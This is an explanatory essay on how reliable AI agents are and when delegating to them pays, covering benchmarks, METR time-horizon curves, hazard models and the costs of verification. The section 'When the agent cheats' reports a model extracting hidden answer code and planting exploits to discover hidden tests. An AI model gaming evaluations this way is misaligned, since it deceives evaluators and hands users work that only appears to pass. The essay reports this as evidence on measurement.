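*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, provides more recent evidence on whether capability brings reliability. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short prompts that most people could answer without special knowledge. For one prompt, the model had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the exam tested models rather than agents.

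*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four prompts, each made up of an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k by requiring a model to be right consistently across both repeated runs and the variations in a family. Its counterpart, family pass@4, measures whether the model can succeed at all.

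The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, and their family pass@4 was 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass^4, 92.4%, which means it gave at least one wrong answer in nearly 8% of families. Faisal writes that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but the top models got only 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong.

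Kelly and colleagues present the results as a gap between what models can do and what they do dependably. The gap is real, and lack of ability can't fully explain it, since the top models had a family pass@4 of 100%. But the results give some support to the view that greater capability makes models more reliable. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and at most 19.5 for the top five, compared with a maximum of 80.1 among all 18. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that frontier models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

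These figures also don't measure how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong, because the researchers chose questions that models had already failed. In May and June 2026 they tried candidate questions four times on each of five models, and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. They also required any failure to have "shock value", meaning it would look absurd in such a capable system. Google is now inviting the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, which will keep the test hard but unrepresentative.

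The kind of mistake an agent makes may matter more to its users than its overall error rate. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions that depended on seeing a picture correctly, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. An agent that works through the screen has to read a new picture after every click, and could misread a number or a button each time.

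## How does reliability change as tasks get longer?

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to get something wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent's chance of succeeding is then p^n, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
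|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent could make only one mistake in every 10,000 steps. But small improvements in reliability per step let an agent finish much longer tasks. Raising that reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task that an agent finishes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

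This rule assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, but the agent in the router errand recovered after the website rejected its form. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. Then 0.5% of its steps leave a mistake behind, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. Steps also aren't independent, since an agent that misreads a customer's name early on may get every later step wrong. Researchers therefore can't work out an agent's success on long tasks from its accuracy on single steps, and have to test it on whole tasks of different lengths.

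### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. METR usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the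 results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 research note, Alexander Barry of METR gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original paper, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

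A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had little background in each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in two hours. A bookkeeper who has known the furniture wholesaler's customers for years might finish a "two-hour" job in twenty minutes.

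A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which places it somewhere between the steady agent and the erratic one.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks. An agent would have to pass 299 randomly chosen tasks of the same length, without a failure, before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. METR's suite had 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours. Tasks for a 99% horizon would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

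Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, considers this gap fatal for anyone who cares about dependability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable answer about the direction of progress, but it doesn't establish how long a task people can dependably delegate today.

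### The latest measurements

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's 50% horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. When METR added Mythos in May 2026, it posted a notice that its suite at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

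The suite had too few hard tasks. METR had enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, but only 31 tasks were that long. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Barry found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

Because there are so few long tasks, better results on easy tasks can lower the 50% horizon. When Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it takes longer to drop to 50%. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon to about 7 hours.

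The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their lengths. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the enlarged suite gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

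METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

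### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, the measured time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating from the model than from any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

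| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of the model's capability. The first row is the most relevant to delegated work, because a person who asks for a working program and gets one that only fools the tests hasn't got what they asked for. But that row may understate the model's capability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without fooling the tests.

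### The constant-hazard model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to calculate an agent's horizon at any success rate from its 50% horizon. He assumed that the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is constant. Ord measured these stretches in human working time, so his model is the p^n rule with minutes in place of steps.

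Under this assumption an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Setting the left side to p and solving for t gives the horizon for a success rate p, which is t = h × log₂(1/p). Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

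Ord assumed a constant hazard because it was the simplest option and fitted the data reasonably well. However, real agents fail at short tasks more often than this assumption predicts, so the 80% horizons it gives are too long. The original METR paper found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is closer to a tenth.

### Hamilton's refit

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Engineers use it to model how machines wear out. It adds one number, the shape k, to the formula:

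chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model again. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. In February, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this had changed his mind. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits better. The estimates clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed as models improved over the years, so progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task rather than from much change in the shape of the curve.

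For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts a 35% success rate on 32-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On one-hour tasks, it predicts 88% rather than 96%. The agent therefore does better than Ord first thought on very long tasks but worse on short ones, which matter more to anyone who needs high reliability.

The 99% horizon is now h × 0.0145^(1/0.6), or about 50 seconds. With a constant hazard, the same agent's horizon would be 14 minutes, more than 15 times as long.

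METR's logistic curve gives a third answer, which varies with the curve's slope, β. The 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours and 80% horizon of 4 hours imply a slope of 1. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
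| Constant hazard | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 50 seconds |
| Logistic, slope of Claude Mythos Preview | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, slope of Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 seconds |

Anthropic released these two models about two months apart. Both slopes are uncertain, so much of the difference between them could be noise. The Weibull figure is similarly sensitive to k. If k were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be almost 9 minutes.

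Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to choose between them. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, which would put the logistic figure at about 17 minutes in this example. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

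The Weibull curve is also doubtful at this extreme. Hamilton estimated a shape parameter of about 0.37 for the people METR timed, which implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than a second. Skilled professionals are surely better than that, so the curve probably stops being accurate somewhere between the tasks METR has tested and the 99% mark. If it is inaccurate for people, the 50-second estimate for agents may also be too low.

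### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

If the hazard fell during a task, a supervisor could check the agent's early work closely and its later work less. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that horizon curves can't show such a fall. The curves compare different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose the hazard within each task is constant, but half of an agent's tasks are familiar, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. Across both kinds, the agent succeeds at 74% of one-hour tasks, 51% of four-hour tasks and 46% of eight-hour tasks. Success drops steeply and then levels off, which looks like a falling hazard. It levels off because the agent already fails nearly all the unfamiliar tasks once they last a few hours, while its success on familiar tasks falls slowly.

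Zhao proves that if differences in difficulty between tasks can take any form, an overall Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within individual tasks. Hamilton's result therefore gives only a lower limit for the shape within tasks, where the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. Pass^2 is the chance that two separate runs both succeed. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as a single two-hour run. If the hazard falls, two runs are riskier, because the agent has to get through the dangerous early part twice. If the hazard rises, they are safer, because neither run reaches the dangerous later part. In Zhao's model, pass^2 equals the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Pass^2 and the ordinary success rate can both be measured,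 so k can be calculated from the distance between their curves.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older data, every interval indicated a rising hazard. Zhao paired runs from different batches because runs launched together can fail together, for instance if a server goes down, and that would look like a rising hazard.

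The newer data are less clear. Only five of the leading models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those showed a rising hazard. When Zhao counted all pairs of runs but used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed one. The analysis also assumes, and the data can't confirm, that runs of a task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that METR's reruns and exclusions didn't depend on the results.

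Even a shape above 1 would have two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as their errors accumulate, or longer tasks may be harder in ways that human time doesn't measure, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Drew Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models doesn't rise evenly with human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

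Zhao concludes that choosing between these explanations would take experiments on the same task at several lengths. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026), reports one of the few such experiments. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up that turn's words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the researchers could lengthen it as much as they liked without making any step harder.

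Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even in models that were almost perfect on the first turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. When asked to complete as many steps as possible in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

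This is direct evidence that the hazard can rise within a task, at least for models that don't reason first. The experiment probably overstates the problem for agents doing ordinary work, because the model got no feedback that its total was wrong. When a website rejects a form, by contrast, the agent can see that something went wrong and has a chance to recover.

### Longer tasks in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates by task length on its own researchers' work. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. With a constant hazard, it would have been about 25 points lower, since 46% squared is 21%. The curve flattens much as it does in METR's data, and Zhao's warning applies here too,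 because these are different tasks with different difficulties.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements gave figures 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how each source defines task length. METR uses the time taken by people new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Most of the rest is probably because the work at these companies is messier than tasks that a program can grade.

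### What is known about 99% horizons

METR has never measured a 99% horizon, so every estimate of one comes from extending a curve well beyond METR's reported results. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the estimates above put the 99% horizon between 25 seconds and 17 minutes. Even by the longest estimate, an agent that finishes half of all two-day jobs would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 17 minutes or less.

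More data of the same kind may not narrow the range of estimates much. Several of them fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that length makes little difference to difficulty. If an agent's success rate is nearly the same for all tasks of those lengths, a tiny change in the rate could move its 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30, or back. Reliability may also have a limit unrelated to task length. METR's Barry tested a version of the curve in which agents fail at least 0.5% of the time however easy the task, which would mean they have no 99.9% horizon. Barry did this partly because research on human error suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

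All of these figures are averages over a mixture of tasks, so they may be too pessimistic for someone who knows the agent well. In the example with two kinds of task, the 99% horizon is less than two minutes for the mixture but 56 minutes for the familiar tasks alone. Jonas Moss, whose reanalysis of METR's data Zhao cites, found that allowing for differences in difficulty changes even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

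A direct test is therefore better evidence of an agent's reliability at a particular job than any of these curves. If the furniture wholesaler checked 300 customer statements prepared by her agent and found no errors, she could be 95% confident that it gets at least 99% right, provided that next month's statements are like the ones she checked.

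## How reliable must an agent be before delegating to it pays?

Suppose the furniture wholesaler now knows that her agent gets a certain job right 99% of the time. That may be far more than she needs or not nearly enough, depending mostly on how cheaply she can check the work and how much an unnoticed mistake would cost her. The break-even reliability is the success rate above which delegating a task costs less than doing it oneself, and it can be 22% or 99% for the same job.

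### Deriving the threshold

Say the job is to work out what a customer owes after a disputed delivery. Five quantities matter:

- H, the cost of doing the task oneself. It takes her an hour, which she values at $50.
- A, the cost of running the agent, here $1.
- V, the cost of checking the result. This takes her 12 minutes, or $10.
- L, the loss from a failure that nobody notices in time, including the cost of redoing the work.
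- p, the agent's success rate.

If she checks every result and never misses a mistake, she always pays A + V, and when the agent fails she also does the job herself. Delegating costs A + V + (1 − p)H on average, which is less than H when:

p > (A + V) / H

With her numbers, the threshold is 11/50, or 22%. An agent that fails three times in four is still worth using, because each failure wastes only $11.

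If she doesn't check at all, delegating costs A + (1 − p)L, and it pays when:

p > 1 − (H − A) / L

The agent then has to succeed 90.2% of the time if an unnoticed mistake costs $500, and 99.0% if it costs $5,000.

Most people who check work miss some mistakes. If she catches a share c of the failures, she redoes those for H each and suffers the loss L on the rest. Delegating pays when:

p > 1 − (H − A − V) / (cH + (1 − c)L)

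If she misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $5,000, the agent must succeed about 93% of the time for delegating to pay, up from 22% if she catches every failure.

| | Unnoticed mistake costs $500 | Unnoticed mistake costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating pays, with perfect checking | above 22% | above 22% |
| Delegating pays, catching 90% of failures | above 59% | above 93% |
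| Delegating pays, with no checking | above 90.2% | above 99.0% |
| Perfect checking is no longer worth its cost | above 97.8% | above 99.8% |

The last row comes from comparing checked with unchecked delegation. Perfect checking costs V and saves L − H whenever the agent fails, so it is worth doing when (1 − p)(L − H) exceeds V. At $5,000 a mistake, an agent with a 99.5% success rate is good enough to use unchecked, but she would still do better by checking its work.

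Because of these thresholds, the same agent can be useful to one person and unusable for another. An unchecked agent with a 95% success rate costs an average of $26 a job, about half the cost of the owner's own time, when a mistake costs $500. When a mistake costs $5,000, the average rises to $251. Task length has a similar effect. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds at 22% of 35-hour tasks, but reaches 99.0% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. If all the costs grew in proportion to task length, the owner could give it tasks of up to about 35 hours with perfect checking, but only up to about 14 minutes with none.

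The formulas also assume that the owner never makes mistakes. If she gets 1% of these jobs wrong and each mistake costs $5,000, the threshold for unchecked work falls from 99.0% to 98.0%. When checking a task takes as long as doing it, delegating with checks isn't worthwhile at any success rate.

### The same sum with measured costs

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this calculation for professional work in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare each model's work with a professional's, without telling them which was which. On the 220 tasks they published, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86, and running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar.

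In their analysis, trying the model once and redoing the work if it falls short costs A + V + (1 − w)H. This is the formula for perfect checking, with w, the model's win rate against the professional, as the success rate. The break-even win rate is about 24%.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, ignoring review | Times cheaper, one try | Times cheaper, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
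| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

Review and rework reduce GPT-5's advantage from 474 times to 1.18 times. GPT-4o is below the threshold, so using it costs more than not using it, and trying again adds to the loss. The last column assumes that every new try has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the instructions between tries. But the assumption is too optimistic for an agent that fails the same task every time.

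The win rate is also a strict measure of success, since it counts work as a failure unless it is better than an expert's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If a professional redid only those, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82% and the work would be about 2.4 times cheaper.

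On the other hand, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic ones. The experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, and each missed failure cost about $30,000 on average, the losses would cancel out the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task. A wrong diagnosis, one of the paper's examples, could easily cost more than that. The reviewers also had another version of the work to compare, which someone who has just delegated a task would not have.

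### Why people switch abruptly

So far the share of mistakes the owner catches has been fixed, but people can choose how hard to look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who picks two numbers between 0 and 1. One is d, the chance of giving a task to the AI, and the other is s, the effort put into checking. The share of AI mistakes the worker catches, φ(s), rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort helps less. It also rises faster for people who are better at checking. The chance that the task ends up right is:

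(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

p_w is the worker's success rate and p_a is the AI's. The terms cover work the worker does by hand, work the AI gets right, and AI mistakes that the worker catches and redoes correctly. The worker weighs the reward for success and the penalty for failure against the effort.

For any level of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. A sloping line is highest at one end, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A tiny change in ability can change the slope from negative to positive, which switches the best choice from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

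In the paper's numerical example, success is worth 8 to the worker and failure is worth −6. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, and the AI, which is free, succeeds 65% of the time. Doing the task by hand is then worth 4.5 minus the cost of the worker's effort, while delegating without checking is worth 3.1. Among people who are bad at checking, someone whose effort cost is 1.39 does everything by hand, while someone whose effort cost is 1.41 delegates everything unchecked, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

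Delegation can also jump suddenly as a worker gets better at checking. If the worker's cost of doing the task is 1, improving their checking skill changes nothing until it crosses a threshold. The worker then switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything, and puts about three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking. The move from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, because checking effort starts at zero and grows.

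A better AI can lead to worse work. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, poor checkers whose effort costs between 0.7 and 1.4 switch from working by hand to using the AI, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. They are better off, but their employer may not be. The same conflict can arise at the wholesaler. Suppose an employee uses an agent with a 98.5% success rate, and a mistake that costs the business $5,000 costs the employee the equivalent of $500 in trouble. For the employee, skipping the check is cheaper, at $8.50 a job instead of $11.75. But each unchecked job costs the business an average of $76, more than the $50 it would have cost to do the work by hand.

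Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15 in about a third less time. This fits the pattern of faster but worse work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The jumps in delegation depend on the model's straight-line assumption. When they add a penalty that rises steeply with the amount delegated, people delegate some of their work and the change becomes gradual.

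### Does checking become the bottleneck?

As agents get cheaper, the cost of checking matters more. If the wholesaler's checks catch every error, making her agent free would lower the success rate at which delegating pays only from 22% to 20%, while halving her checking time would lower it to 12%. Even with a free agent that never failed, checking would cost her $10 a job for as long as she kept doing it.

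Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. In their model, more computing power and knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of checking it is:

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A task is safe to automate only if the agent is cheaper than a person and checking its work costs less than someone is willing to pay. Computing power can grow much faster than the human time available for checking, so the gap grows between the work agents can do and the work people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen further because automating junior work removes the practice through which people learn to check, and because experts' corrections become training data for automating more of their field. Companies will use unchecked agents anyway, because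 others bear part of the harm.

*Agent Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. It assumes an agent with a half-life of five hours, a person who costs $150 an hour, and review at 15% of that rate. The agent costs half as much as the person on eight-hour tasks but 37% more on 16-hour ones. The model includes the cost of only one review per finished task, but someone has to check each failed attempt to know that it failed. Correcting this raises the agent's cost on eight-hour tasks from 50% to about 65% of the person's. Because the model assumes a constant hazard, the agent needs so many attempts at long tasks that delegating them doesn't pay. After Hamilton found that the hazard may fall, a follow-up, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, treats checking as the main constraint instead.

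Catalini and colleagues are right that checking takes a growing share of the cost, but they partly assume their conclusion by modeling unchecked work as adding nothing to output. By the break-even formula, an unchecked agent with a 99.9% success rate does the wholesaler's $50 job for $6 on average, even when each mistake costs $5,000. Checking is a bottleneck only until agents are reliable enough to work without it, and how soon that happens depends on the cost of mistakes.

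How easily people can check an agent's work also depends on the task. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which can take years to prove good or bad. They point out that AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds. A mathematical proof can be easy to check even if nobody understands how the AI found it.

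Edits to a long document are harder to check than they look. ITPro's *'LLMs are unreliable delegates'* describes a test in which Microsoft researchers had 19 models make a series of edits to documents from 52 fields. The best models of last spring, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. They often worked perfectly for a while and then lost a lot of content at once, so spot checks of the early edits would have missed the damage. The researchers called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, and Python programming was the only field in which most models did so.

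The effort a check takes also depends on who does it. The wholesaler needs three minutes to read a final notice and remember that she promised the customer more time by phone, while an outside accountant who doesn't know about the call could study the same letter all day and find nothing wrong.

### Can AI do the checking?

If another AI could check the work, V would fall along with A. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because an AI checker may miss the same errors as the agent.

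The break-even formula shows how much that matters. Suppose the wholesaler replaces her own check with an AI checker that costs $1 and caught 90% of the mistakes in a trial. If each missed mistake loses her $5,000, her threshold falls from 93% to 91%. But if the checker misreads emails in the same way as the agent, it might catch only half of the agent's mistakes, and the true threshold would be 98%. With a 95% agent, she would expect each job to cost $29 on average, but it would really cost $128. A shared blind spot doesn't necessarily make the checker useless, and she could measure the effect by checking a sample herself.

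GDPval offers some evidence on how well AI judges professional work. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader was nearly as good as a second expert at predicting an expert's preference, but these figures don't measure how well it finds hidden mistakes.

Programmers have gone furthest in trying AI checkers, mostly on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over most of this reviewing, leaving people to approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone is legally accountable. But in a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 12% of developers said they used another AI tool to review agents' code, while 56% inspected the changes themselves. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026)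 analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that when an AI agent started one, it ended after the agent's first comment at least 85% of the time. Reviews of human code by humans led to changes more often than reviews involving AI agents. Developers may have ignored good comments, so these results don't measure the AI's accuracy, but they suggest that AI reviews haven't yet replaced human ones.

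### How much time people spend on it

Surveys suggest that checking and repairs use up a substantial part of the time AI saves, though most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people who work mainly on computers, for an institute sponsored by the AI company Glean. Respondents said AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours making it usable. Of those 6.4 hours, 3.9 went on supervising and debugging and 2.3 on giving the AI background information, although the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes the 6.4 hours as checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Subtracting any of these figures from 11 may not give the true saving, since respondents may already have allowed for some of this work when they estimated the 11 hours.

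Other surveys give similar amounts. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI 'workslop'* describes a survey by the automation company Zapier in which more than 1,100 business users spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. The software company Workday found that rework consumed nearly 40% of the time AI saved, according to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*.

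An independent survey casts doubt on the size of the savings. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026. Only 9% of workers, or about one in five of those who used AI at least monthly, said it saved them eight hours a week or more. The 11-hour average is probably high because the people Glean's institute surveyed used AI more than most workers and held more senior jobs.

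These are also only the losses people noticed. In the Work AI Index, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI work they couldn't explain, and 12% had knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong. A worker's estimate of what AI saved may leave out the time colleagues later spend repairing such work.

Records from software teams don't depend on people's estimates. Faros AI, which sells analytics to such teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams using a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a later Faros study of 22,000 developers. When organisations used AI most, their median time in review was more than five times what it was when they used AI least, and merges without review rose by 31.3%. Time in review can include waiting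 in a queue, so reviewers may not have been doing five times as much work. But we would expect longer review times and more skipped reviews if checking were the bottleneck.

Developers' accounts fit this. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers about six kinds of work, and on average they reported spending less time on all of them except reviewing.

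The burden of reviewing code may fall mainly on the most experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released its Copilot assistant as a preview in 2021. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. That version of Copilot only suggested code while a person programmed, so agents that write whole changes could have a larger effect.

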